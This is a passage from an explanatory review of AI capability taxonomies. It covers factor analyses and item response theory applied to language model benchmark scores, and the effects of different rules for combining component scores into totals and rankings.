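If the reasoning and language factors correlate at 0.3, the scores support two categories, but if they correlate at 1, the two names refer to a single factor. The top two rows are the same in both cases, so checking only that the reasoning tests agree with one another doesn't show whether reasoning is separate from language.

In practice, analysts see only the correlations and must infer the factors from them. With four tests, they can check by hand whether one factor is enough. They split the tests into two pairs, multiply the correlations within each pair together, and repeat this for the other two pairings. If there is only one factor, all three products are equal. In the last column, 0.72 × 0.63, 0.81 × 0.56 and 0.63 × 0.72 all come to 0.45. In the column before it, the first pairing still gives 0.45 but the other two give 0.04,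 so a single factor could not have produced those scores.

Studies usually report how much of the variance in scores the factors explain. In this example, the share for each test is the square of its loading, so the reasoning factor explains 81% of the variance in the syllogism scores. The average over the four tests is 69% whether the factors correlate at 0.3 or at 1, so a high figure doesn't show that the categories are separate.

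An exploratory analysis lets every test load on every factor. A confirmatory analysis fixes some loadings at zero in advance, for example by preventing a syllogism test from loading on the language factor. This tests a particular taxonomy more directly. Analysts then compare the correlations implied by the factors with the observed ones. Two common measures of fit are the comparative fit index (CFI), which should be at least 0.90 and ideally at least 0.95, and the root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA), which should be at most 0.10 and ideally at most 0.06.

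### A few factors, or one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first such study of language models. It analysed HELM's results for 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, labelled comprehension, language modelling (predicting the next word) and reasoning. Together they explained 82% of the variance. Ryan Burnell is also first author on DeepMind's framework.

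The factors only partly matched HELM's headings. HELM lists eight of the 27 tasks under reasoning. The team's Bayesian analysis, which assigns each task to at most one factor, put five of those eight in the reasoning factor. Of the other three, it put two tests of deductive reasoning in the comprehension factor and assigned a set of questions from the law school admission test to no factor. The reasoning factor also contained four tasks from other headings, including BBQ, a test of social bias.

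Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence was thin. Their factor model fit the data poorly (CFI 0.70, RMSEA 0.26), and 17 of the 29 models they analyzed came from two companies, OpenAI and Cohere. Two versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT scored 3.6 and 3.1 on the reasoning factor, and no other model scored above 1.1. The factor may therefore largely reflect how those two models differed from the rest.

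In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac used a much larger sample. According to Ryan Kearns's Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they started with 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and kept 591 after removing near-duplicates. They tried to group the tests under headings from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. They did get one with a general factor that every test loaded on, plus one factor that mixed reading and writing with specialised knowledge. The general factor explained about 66% of the variance.

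More recent models show the same pattern. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) analysed 156 models on ten standard benchmarks and found that a single factor explained 75% of the variance. This is consistent with Zhu's average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks.

These results don't strictly contradict the 2023 study. Its three factors were positively correlated, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.51, so a general factor could sit above them, as the root sits above the domains in a taxonomy. But if one factor explains three-quarters of the differences between models, separate categories can explain at most the remaining quarter.

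### Is the general factor just size?

Kearns, who also worked on the review of 445 benchmarks, argues that the general factor mostly reflects model size, measured by the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Larger models do better on almost every test, so scores on any two tests will correlate even if the tests have no ability in common. Similarly, spelling and long jump scores would correlate strongly among children aged 5 to 15 because older children are better at both.

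The thesis, which Kearns submitted in 2025 and released in February 2026, proposes a "structured capabilities model" that treats size as an input. It has two parts:

capability = w × log(number of parameters) + remainder

adjusted score = loadings × capabilities + error

Each capability has its own weight w, which measures how much that capability grows with model size. The remainder accounts for differences in ability between models of the same size. The error has the same role as in the ordinary factor model.

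The scores need adjusting because they don't rise linearly with ability, but start at the level of guessing and flatten out near 100%. Apart from a rescaling for each test, the adjusted score is log[(score − c)/(1 − score)], where c is the score from guessing. If each question has two options, c is 0.5, and going from 90% to 95% raises the adjusted score twice as much as going from 75% to 80%.

Kearns used results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models that stopped taking submissions in March 2025. The sample has 4,395 models, with scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles that were difficult for older models. The subtasks include detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. A standard procedure, which keeps only factors stronger than those in random data, suggested five factors.

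| Version | RMSEA | Share of the explained variance, largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out (ordinary factor model) | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Adjusted scores, size left out | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Adjusted scores, size included (structured capabilities model) | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

In the ordinary version, one factor dominates. In the structured version, two large factors and a smaller one replace it, and Kearns takes this as a sign that the general factor was an illusion created by size. But the middle row has almost the same split without any information about size, so it was evidently the adjustment of the scores that broke up the dominant factor.

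Other results also suggest that size is only part of the explanation. It accounts for 47% of the variation in the dominant factor. When Kearns removed the effect of size from every subtask, the average correlation between subtasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48, which is still substantial. The three main factors in the structured version also remain closely tied to size, as its design implies. Size accounts for 38% to 55% of the variation in each.

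Whether including size improves the fit depends on the index. With adjusted scores, leaving size out gives a slightly better absolute fit (a CFI of 0.984 against 0.978), but including it does better on two criteria that weigh fit against complexity. Including size adds only five parameters and lowers the Akaike information criterion, where lower is better, from 222,038 to 218,743. The Bayesian information criterion drops by a similar amount. These drops show, unsurprisingly, that a language model's size helps to explain its scores.

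Kearns then tested whether the capabilities predict scores on a new task, and compared the results with those of "observational scaling laws", a method Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2024. That method condenses the benchmark scores with principal component analysis, which has no error term and so treats a benchmark's quirks as part of a model's capabilities. For each of the 19 subtasks, Kearns estimated capabilities from the other 18, used the weakest 80% of models to learn how the capabilities relate to the missing subtask, and predicted the scores of the strongest 20%.

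| Method | Average squared error on the strongest models |
|---|---|
| Structured capabilities | 1.156 |
| Observational scaling laws | 1.473 |
| Size alone | 3.561 |

Both methods did far better than size alone, so models' scores contain useful information that model size does not. The advantage of structured capabilities over observational scaling laws is much less certain. It was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one subtask, on working out when a person could have done something. Structured capabilities had the lower error on 12 of the 19 subtasks, but a fair coin would come up heads at least 12 times in 19 tosses about 18% of the time.

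The three main factors also group skills differently from the usual headings. One covers counting, reading tables and parsing simple formulas, and improves even in fairly small models. Another covers sarcasm and causal judgement and, more weakly, logical deduction and spotting fallacies. The third covers problems that require keeping track of many steps, and is mostly present in the largest models. Sarcasm and logical deduction partly share a factor in these data, although Fudan's taxonomy would put sarcasm under pragmatic competence and logical deduction under reasoning.

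Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, came to nearly the opposite view, that the general factor is real and that model size is one of the things that increase it. They studied more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard, using individual answers from six benchmarks, including BIG-Bench Hard, and controlling for who submitted each model and how it was tuned. The general factor grew very consistently with size. Once they had separated it out, size had a clear effect on only one of the six benchmark-specific factors, the one for the knowledge test MMLU-Pro.

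The two teams partly disagree about what counts as an ability. Age explains why older children are better at both spelling and long jump, but their improvement is still real. Likewise, larger models really are better at most of these tests. However, Kearns's argument rules out the common inference that a general factor, found in a sample with a wide range of model sizes, shows that models have a single general intelligence that they apply to every task. Size could be improving many separate abilities at once.

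### Does a tree fit?

Hardy and colleagues also compared six structures, including one tree. The AUC below is the same measure as ADeLe's AUROC, calculated only on answers that were not used to fit the structures.

| Structure | RMSEA | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| A separate, unrelated factor for each benchmark | 0.09 | 0.95 |
| One general factor | 0.06 | 0.90 |
| A tree, with a general factor above one factor for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.94 |
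| Correlated factors, one for each benchmark | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| A general factor alongside unrelated benchmark factors | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| A general factor alongside correlated benchmark factors | 0.04 | 0.77 |

The last structure has the best RMSEA but predicts new answers poorly, which suggests it is flexible enough to fit noise. The team preferred the structure with a general factor and unrelated benchmark factors, but the tree did almost as well. At first sight, the tree's performance is encouraging for people who build hierarchical taxonomies.

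The team then shuffled the questions randomly among the benchmarks, keeping the number in each the same, and fitted the structures again. The more flexible structures still fitted well, even though the benchmark labels were now meaningless. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a taxonomy groups tests correctly. Researchers who report that a tree fits the data should also report how well the same tree fits shuffled data.

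### From benchmarks to single questions

Most factor analyses reduce each benchmark to a single score, which can hide differences between its questions. Item response theory (IRT), another tool from psychology, starts from individual answers. In the version that Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) use in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, the probability that a model gets a question right is:

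P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

This curve has the same shape as ADeLe's, with θ for the model's ability and b for the question's difficulty. IRT estimates the difficulty from which models got the question right, instead of using a rating from GPT-4o as ADeLe does. The steepness, a, is the question's discrimination, or how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has an 88% chance of answering correctly if the question's discrimination is 2, but only a 62% chance if it is 0.5.

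Multidimensional IRT allows for several abilities. With two, the usual formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − b)))

Each question now has a discrimination for each ability, which works much like a loading. Suppose a question from a safety benchmark has a discrimination of 0.3 for safety and 1.5 for reasoning, with b equal to 1. A model with a safety level of 2 and a reasoning level of 0 has a 40% chance of getting it right. A model with those levels reversed has an 88% chance. Success on this question would depend much more on reasoning than on safety, even though it comes from a safety benchmark.

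*BenchMIRT*, a multidimensional IRT method that the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in September 2026, found roughly this pattern in some real benchmarks. Ai2 fitted it to the answers of 100 models to more than 34,000 questions from six general reasoning benchmarks and ten benchmarks in a safety suite. Ai2 gave the method no information about what each benchmark was meant to measure, but it found two main factors, which matched safety and general reasoning. The same factors appeared each time Ai2 repeated the analysis.

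Most benchmarks lined up with their labels, but several safety benchmarks did not:

- **BBQ** tests whether models rely on stereotypes, but it followed reasoning much more closely than safety. In one question, about a grandfather and grandson booking an Uber, the model has to keep track of who is who and use the evidence given.
- **WMDP** tests dangerous knowledge, such as how to misuse a biological agent, and counts a refusal or a wrong answer as the safe result. Models that were better at reasoning scored worse on it.
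- **WildJailbreak** mixes harmful prompts, which followed safety, with harmless prompts that check for excessive refusal, which followed reasoning.
- **HarmBench** consists mainly of harmful requests, which followed safety. Its requests for copyrighted text, such as song lyrics, did so much less.

The result for BBQ is especially credible because Burnell and colleagues found the same thing in 2023 with older models and a different method. Ren and colleagues also reported in 2024 that scores on safety benchmarks can correlate with general capability. If a taxonomy lists such a benchmark under "safety", a developer can improve its safety score just by releasing a more capable model, although on WMDP the added capability would make the model look less safe.

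Ai2's result doesn't show that safety is a single ability, because with ten safety benchmarks and six reasoning benchmarks, the largest contrast in the data was likely to be between those two groups. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed 134 models on eight safety benchmarks alone, and found that one factor explained only 47% of the variance, while three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

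Models that were good at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on a benchmark that rewards answering harmless ones, with correlations of about −0.7. Averaging the two scores would hide this trade-off. The labels also matched the scores poorly. Five of the eight benchmarks are supposed to test the refusal of harmful requests, but they were spread across all three factors.

The contextual harm factor may partly reflect how the benchmarks are scored. The two that define it, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, are the only ones of the eight that use string matching, which looks for set phrases in the answer. If some models tend to refuse in words that string matching misses, their scores on both benchmarks would drop together even if the benchmarks tested unrelated things. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factor names summarise patterns in the data and may not be valid constructs,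 and that they can't clearly decide between two factors and three.

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that even the questions within one benchmark, HarmBench, don't fit a single factor, which agrees with Ai2's finding about the copyright requests. It also warns that groups of related models are small (21 from OpenAI and 11 from Anthropic in its sample), so more elaborate comparisons between developers may not be reliable.

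### What a failed match means

When scores don't follow a taxonomy's categories, the obvious conclusion is that the taxonomy is wrong. Kearns favours deriving capabilities from models' scores rather than from theories of the human mind. There is some evidence for this view in the results for deduction. Psychologists would normally put deduction under reasoning, but it went with comprehension in the 2023 study and partly with sarcasm in Kearns's data. If this keeps happening with new tests and new models, "reasoning" is probably a poor category for language models.

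Defenders of a taxonomy can reply that tests mix skills, so scores can correlate even when the underlying abilities are separate. Suppose reasoning and language are uncorrelated, one test score is 0.8 × reasoning + 0.6 × language, and another is 0.6 × reasoning + 0.8 × language. The two scores correlate at 0.96, and anyone looking only at them would conclude that there is one ability.

Burnell and colleagues also note that many of the HELM tasks they analysed were designed around a format, such as question answering, rather than a cognitive demand. Tests that each target one cognitive demand might therefore separate abilities that ordinary benchmarks merge. Haznitrama and colleagues adapted three tests from neuropsychology, including Raven's matrices, in which the test-taker works out which shape completes a pattern. Models' scores on the picture version correlated at only 0.09 with their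 average on standard benchmarks. But the team tested just ten models, and the picture version also depends on how well a model sees, so the low correlation could mean only that vision varies separately from other abilities.

The taxonomy and the tests may also both be sound, but the models too alike. Factor analysis can only distinguish abilities that vary separately across the sample. People with long arms usually have long legs, so a factor analysis of limb measurements would find a strong "size" factor, even though arms and legs are different things. If developers all train on similar mixtures of text and code, a model that is good at reasoning and bad at language may not exist, even though someone could build one.

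A sample of thousands of models doesn't solve this problem if most are near-copies. Hardy and colleagues point out that many leaderboard entries are adjusted or merged versions of a small number of base models. Counting them as independent makes results look more precise than they are and biases the factors towards the most popular model families. Ilić and Gignac discarded about 85% of their sample for similar reasons. Kearns kept every model with complete results, which is a reason to be wary of the thesis's fit indices.

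These explanations lead to different predictions. If the problem is impure tests, better tests should separate the categories in the same set of models. If the problem is that the models are too alike, the existing tests should separate the categories once the sample includes more unusual models, such as small ones with specialised training. If neither change helps, the problem is probably the taxonomy itself.

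Researchers can also change a model and see which scores change. There are already hints that training can improve some abilities while weakening others. In the 2023 study, models trained to follow instructions were better at reasoning but worse at predicting text. In the leaderboard data of Hardy and colleagues, models with similar training scored much higher on the instruction-following factor but lower on the factor for MuSR, a benchmark of long reasoning puzzles in story form. These results are evidence of separate abilities that a large general factor can hide. However, both results compare models that different developers chose to train differently. A cleaner experiment would train copies of one model on one ability at a time.

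Until someone has checked whether a taxonomy's categories match the way models' scores vary, its users should be careful about reading a profile of scores as a list of strengths and weaknesses. Suppose a reasoning test and a language test each have a reliability of 0.9, meaning that 90% of the variance in scores reflects real differences between models. If the two tests correlate at 0.3, the gap between a model's two scores has a reliability of (0.9 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.86. If they correlate at 0.8, which is typical of current benchmarks, the reliability of the gap is only 0.5, so half of the variation in models' apparent relative strength in reasoning would be noise.

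## How are component scores combined into higher-level scores?

A hospital with scores on 35 benchmarks usually wants fewer numbers, so taxonomy builders often combine the scores into one per category, and sometimes into a single total. Every way of combining scores gives some benchmarks more influence than others. If builders don't choose the weights, the weights depend on how many benchmarks each category contains.

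### The shape of the tree as a set of weights

In 2025 MedHELM had 35 benchmarks, spread unevenly over five categories. Here are the categories, with scores for two invented models, A and B, and each category's weight under two ways of averaging.

| Category | Benchmarks | Model A | Model B | Weight if benchmarks are averaged | Weight if categories are averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical decision support | 10 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 28.6% | 20% |
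| Patient communication and education | 8 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 22.9% | 20% |
| Clinical note generation | 6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 17.1% | 20% |
| Medical research assistance | 6 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 17.1% | 20% |
| Administration and workflow | 5 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 14.3% | 20% |

Averaging all 35 benchmarks puts model A ahead of model B, 0.714 to 0.689, but averaging the five category scores puts B ahead, 0.704 to 0.700. The models differ in only two categories, with A leading by 0.20 in decision support and B by 0.22 in administration. A therefore wins whenever decision support has more than 1.1 times the weight of administration. Decision support has twice the weight of administration when benchmarks are averaged, but the two have equal weight when categories are averaged.

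Averaging within subcategories changes the weights again. Bedi and colleagues report that 15 of MedHELM's 22 subcategories contain a single benchmark and the other seven contain two to five. If a tester averages within subcategories, then within categories, then over the five categories, a lone benchmark in one of administration's four subcategories has a weight of 1/5 × 1/4, or 5%. A benchmark that shares a decision support subcategory with four others has a weight of 1%. These weights result from how the benchmarks are grouped, not from a judgement about which work matters more to patients.

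The effect can be much larger in a lopsided tree. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a generality score with four cognitive domains on one branch and sensorimotor ability alone on the other, and gives each branch half the weight. A system with perfect cognitive scores and no sensorimotor ability would get 50%, compared with 80% under a flat average of the same five domains.

### Rules for combining scores

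Most higher-level scores come from one of the five rules below. The example compares model C, which scores 0.9 on three components and 0.1 on a fourth, with model D, which scores 0.6 on all four. The first three components form one category, and the fourth is its own category.

| Rule | Formula | C | D | Can a strength hide a weakness? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat mean | (s₁ + … + sₙ)/n | 0.70 | 0.60 | Yes |
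| Level-by-level mean | (m₁ + … + mₖ)/k | 0.50 | 0.60 | Yes, but less easily if the weak component has its own category |
| Weighted mean | w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ | 0.82 | 0.60 | Yes, especially if the weak component has a small weight |
| Geometric mean | (s₁ × … × sₙ)^(1/n) | 0.52 | 0.60 | Much less, and a zero anywhere makes the total zero |
| Win rate | Comparisons won ÷ comparisons made | 75% | 25% | Yes, because the size of a defeat doesn't count |

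Each s is a component's score, each m is the mean score of one of the k categories, and the weights w add up to 1. In the example, the weights are 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1.

The first two rules are special cases of the weighted mean. In all three, a gain on one component offsets a loss on another at a fixed rate. With a geometric mean, the rate depends on how low the scores are. Raising C's weakest score from 0.1 to 0.2 increases its geometric mean by 19%, while raising one of its strong scores from 0.9 to 1.0 increases it by less than 3%.

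A weighted mean is suitable when the components are different kinds of task and the weights reflect how often each kind comes up. A mean overstates success if every component is a necessary step of one job.

A separate problem is that scores on different benchmarks may not be in comparable units. Suppose models range from 0.20 to 0.90 on one benchmark and from 0.80 to 0.84 on another. A flat mean gives the two equal weight, but the first will almost always decide the ranking. Win rate avoids this problem because it uses only the order of the models on each benchmark, so both count equally. However, it also treats a lead of 0.001 the same as a lead of 0.5.

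### MedHELM's two leaders

MedHELM's 2025 results for nine models include both a win rate and an average over all 35 benchmarks. They show how the rule for combining scores can change which model ranks first.

| Model | Win rate | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| o3-mini | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 | 0.73 |
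| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.42 | 0.70 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.39 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 Instruct | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.24 | 0.67 |

DeepSeek R1 has the highest win rate, but o3-mini has the highest average score. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini also swap places between the two rankings. Bedi and colleagues attribute o3-mini's high average to its results in clinical decision support, which has more benchmarks than any other category. Averaging the five category scores instead would reduce that category's weight from 29% to 20%, so o3-mini would benefit less from its strength there.

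The gap between the top two models is also small. Each model was compared with eight others on 35 benchmarks, or 280 comparisons per model, so two percentage points of win rate come to about six comparisons. These totals give a buyer little reason to prefer either model.

Comparing one model's scores across categories is even riskier. Most models scored highest in note generation and patient communication (0.74 to 0.89) and lowest in administration (0.53 to 0.63). Bedi and colleagues suggest that models are better at writing free text than at structured reasoning. But a jury of three language models grades the free-text answers, while most other benchmarks use stricter rules such as exact match, so part of the gap could come from more lenient grading.

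### Weights chosen on purpose

Hudson (2026), in *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation*, sets explicit weights for a much larger tree. Hudson, who works at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, sorts 452 public benchmarks into 41 work activities from the occupational database O\*NET, and combines those into 38 areas of banking. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1:

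weight = discrimination × coverage × recency

Discrimination is how far apart the ten best recent models score. Coverage is the share of recent models with a published result, and recency is how new those models are. The three values are multiplied, so a benchmark with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of only 0.054, even though it separates the best models well. Within each work activity, a benchmark counts as a "match" between every pair of models that have scores on it. The results update the models' Elo ratings, as in chess, and matches on benchmarks with higher weights change the ratings more.

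This handles old benchmarks well, because a test that every leading model passes loses its influence automatically. It suits a bank less well, because developers decide which results to publish. A specialised compliance test that few of them report gets a low weight however much it matters to the bank, as Hudson acknowledges. Hudson also doesn't correct for counting benchmarks more than once. The 452 benchmarks appear in 1,750 places in the tree, nearly four each, so a popular general test can influence the scores of several activities that look like separate evidence.

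Weights also give developers an incentive to improve on some benchmarks more than others. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) treats training on a benchmark's data as a way to manipulate a ranking. Under MedHELM's three-level average, improving on an administration benchmark that is alone in its subcategory would raise a model's overall score five times as much as the same improvement on a benchmark in the largest decision support subcategory.

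### A profile instead of a total

Google DeepMind's framework gives a separate score for each of its ten faculties instead of combining them into an overall score. Burnell and colleagues propose giving people and AI systems the same tasks under the same conditions, then reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms on each faculty. The comparison group would be a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education (high school in the United States).

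Percentiles put every faculty in the same unit, so a reader can see that a system is, for example, at the 95th percentile for reasoning and the 20th for learning. Burnell and colleagues expect a system that falls below the median on any faculty to struggle with at least some real work, even if it scores high on the others.

They describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. That is true for each faculty separately, but it is easy to misread as a claim about people across all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on every one. Human abilities are positively correlated, so the real share would be higher, but still well under half. The claim is safer at the top of the scale. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten must outperform at least 90% of people on every faculty at once, since at most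 1% can beat it on each.

Burnell and colleagues name three main sources of uncertainty in such a profile:

- **Task quality.** Poor prompts or too little variety can make the results uninformative.
- **Construct validity.** Tasks may fail to isolate the faculty, or a system may have seen them in training.
- **Stochasticity.** The same system can give very different answers when it repeats a task, particularly one with many steps.

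The human sample adds further uncertainty. With 100 people, a system truly at the 50th percentile could easily appear anywhere from about the 40th to the 60th.

A profile also leaves testers to decide how to weight the tasks within each ability. To place a system on the memory scale, for example, they have to combine its results on many memory tasks. Burnell and colleagues leave the method open, suggesting either simple aggregation or item response theory, which accounts for differences in the tasks' difficulty. If a tester includes ten tests of factual recall and one of remembering to do something later, the memory percentile will mostly reflect factual recall.

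### One number for general intelligence

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) adds scores for ten cognitive abilities into a total. The abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, and each is worth 10%. A system that reaches 100% counts as AGI, which the paper defines as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult.

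| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

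Hendrycks and colleagues chose equal weights to reward breadth, but the weights are equal only at the top level. Oddly, planning counts for as much as the ability to move a mouse pointer quickly and accurately. Each is 1% of the total, because planning is a tenth of on-the-spot reasoning and pointer movement is a tenth of speed. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes that the theory behind the ten abilities is independent of AI, which makes them harder to adjust to suit a conclusion, but that the proponents still chose the weights and the rule for combining scores, and need to disclose those choices.

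The main criticism is that a sum can hide a near-zero component score. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% on speed would earn nine points even if it couldn't store new memories. Reynolds doubts that such a system deserves to be called generally intelligent. In the table, GPT-5 scored zero on memory storage and still got more than half marks overall.

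Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a stricter rule, based on a family of averages:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p)

When p is 1, the generalized mean is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down even more. Fourati calculates the generalized mean for every p from −1 to 1 and averages the results to get a "coherence" score.

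| Model | p = 1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0 | p = −0.5 | p = −1 | Coherence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 27% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| GPT-5 | 58% | 50% | 16% | 0% | 0% | 24% |

(Fourati's ordinary mean for GPT-5 is one point higher than the total in *A Definition of AGI*.)

The table shows how much the combination rule matters, but the coherence score has a serious weakness. A geometric mean that includes a zero should be zero, and GPT-5 gets 16% only because Fourati replaces zeros with one millionth of full marks. Replacing them with 1% of full marks would raise GPT-5's geometric mean to about 39% and its coherence score from 24% to about 36%, with no change in the model's performance. Tests can barely distinguish these two success rates, since a model with a true rate of 1% would fail all of 100 questions more than a third of the time.

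Fourati also argues that the coherence scores are realistic because they are close to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 got 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, and GPT-4 got about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak support because a percentage of puzzles solved and a percentage of human proficiency are different quantities, and each model is matched with a different test.

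A strict rule can also mislead. When Fourati applies the geometric mean within auditory processing, GPT-5's score drops from 60% to nearly zero because it scored zero on phonetics, rhythm and musical judgement, even though it got full marks for speech recognition. For someone who needs meetings transcribed, the 60% would be more useful, and the separate scores would be even more useful.

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score "could be misleading", giving the example of a system that scores 90% overall but has no memory storage. They recommend publishing the profile of component scores as well, and accept that other weights could be reasonable. Fourati also concedes that no single number can fully capture general intelligence.

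Another defence of the simple sum is that, like the geometric and harmonic means, it reaches 100% only if every component does. The choice among these rules therefore doesn't affect whether a system counts as AGI under this definition. It affects only partial scores, but those are what people quote. Reading 57% as "more than halfway to AGI" assumes that points are equally hard to gain and equally useful wherever they come from, and nothing in the scoring supports that.

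### Rankings as elections

Many users of a total care only about the order of the models. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, compare a ranking based on several tasks to an election in which the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. This allows them to apply Arrow's theorem, a 1950 result about voting. For three or more models, no rule that uses only each task's ranking can satisfy all of these conditions:

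- No single task dictates the overall ranking.
- If every task ranks one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.
- The rule works for every possible combination of rankings.

Win rate does not meet the third condition. Zhang and Hardt give an example with nine tasks and three models, here called P, Q and R, and then add a fourth model, S.

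| Tasks | Order before | Order after |
|---|---|---|
| Four tasks | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
| Three tasks | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| Two tasks | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before model S is added, P and Q tie with ten wins each and R has seven. Afterwards Q has 19 wins and P has 16, because Q beats S on all nine tasks and P beats it on only six. The order of P and Q on each task has not changed. A developer's model could therefore move up a leaderboard because another developer released a mediocre one.

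Average scores don't have this problem, because adding a model doesn't change the other models' averages. Zhang and Hardt instead tested averages by supposing that random answers replaced part of a task's answer key. This shrinks the gaps between models on that task without changing their expected order, so it affects the ranking in the same way as giving the task less weight. They then searched for the combination of changes that changed the overall ranking most.

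In seven benchmarks that use averages, the more differently the tasks ranked the models, the more the overall ranking could change (a correlation of 0.96). On the Open LLM Leaderboard, with six quite different tasks and 100 models, one model could move about 85 places. When every task kept at least half of its original answers, the largest move was still about 45 places. On SuperGLUE, whose tasks mostly rank models similarly, the largest move was a third of the ranking. When Zhang and Hardt added extra models to eleven benchmarks that use win rates, they found a weaker version of the same pattern.

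These are worst cases, and no sensible builder would choose such extreme weights. The trade-off is still awkward for taxonomies, because people build them to combine different kinds of tasks. A total score is most stable when the tasks rank models the same way, but that is also when extra tasks add the least information about the ranking.

Later work suggests that the difficulty isn't universal. *Beyond Arrow* (Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues, 2026) compares models on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, using measures of accuracy and efficiency. It reports cycles in 51 of the subjects, meaning that one model beats a second on most measures, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. In formal logic, for example, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4, each on at least two of accuracy, speed and answer length.

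But cycles can't occur if the measures are "single-peaked", meaning that the models can be lined up so that each measure ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. For example, if the models are lined up by size, the smallest might rank highest on speed, the largest on accuracy, and one in the middle on some other measure. Gordienko and colleagues found that this condition held for all 57 subjects in 1,426 of 3,486 combinations of models and measures. In those cases a majority vote gives a consistent ranking, though using one still assumes that each measure should get one vote.

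Model rankings may also differ between tasks partly because developers prepare their models differently. In a talk for the Friday Talks (2025) series, Guanhua Zhang reported that rankings on different tasks became much more alike when every model first received the same training for each task. A single factor then dominated the results on 24 tasks. This makes a total score a more meaningful measure of a model's potential, but a hospital that uses a model as released needs to know how it performs without the extra training.

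In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt has since written that benchmarks in general followed no scientific principles and should not have worked, yet did. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an interview from October, reports that he considers them fundamentally broken but fixable. A total score may similarly help developers compete and improve without soundly measuring anything in particular.

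### When a single total is defensible

A total score is easiest to justify when it informs a specific decision and that decision determines the weights. If 40% of a hospital's requests are for visit notes and 10% are for billing codes, a mean weighted by each task's share of requests estimates how often the model will succeed. This requires scores that are success rates on tasks like the hospital's own, so a jury's ratings can't simply be added to exact-match scores. The hospital may also want to give more weight to tasks where mistakes do more harm.

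Some requirements should stay out of the average. Good notes don't make up for leaking patients' data, for example. The hospital can set a minimum for each such requirement, reject any model that falls short, and then compare the remaining models' totals. This keeps the advantage of a strict rule without a formula in which one near-zero score outweighs all the others.

A total is also a defensible way to rank models if no reasonable change of weights alters the order. When one model beats another in every category, it ranks higher under any set of positive weights. This is common when the models differ greatly in overall ability, since scores on most benchmarks rise together. It is much less common among the leading models, which buyers most want help choosing between.

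When two models have similar overall scores, publishing the weights at which their order changes is more useful than naming a winner. In the example of models A and B, a hospital can choose without setting exact weights for all five categories. It only has to decide whether decision support matters more than 1.1 times as much as administration. If its managers can't agree on that, they have no grounds for calling either model better overall.

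## What is left unmeasured?

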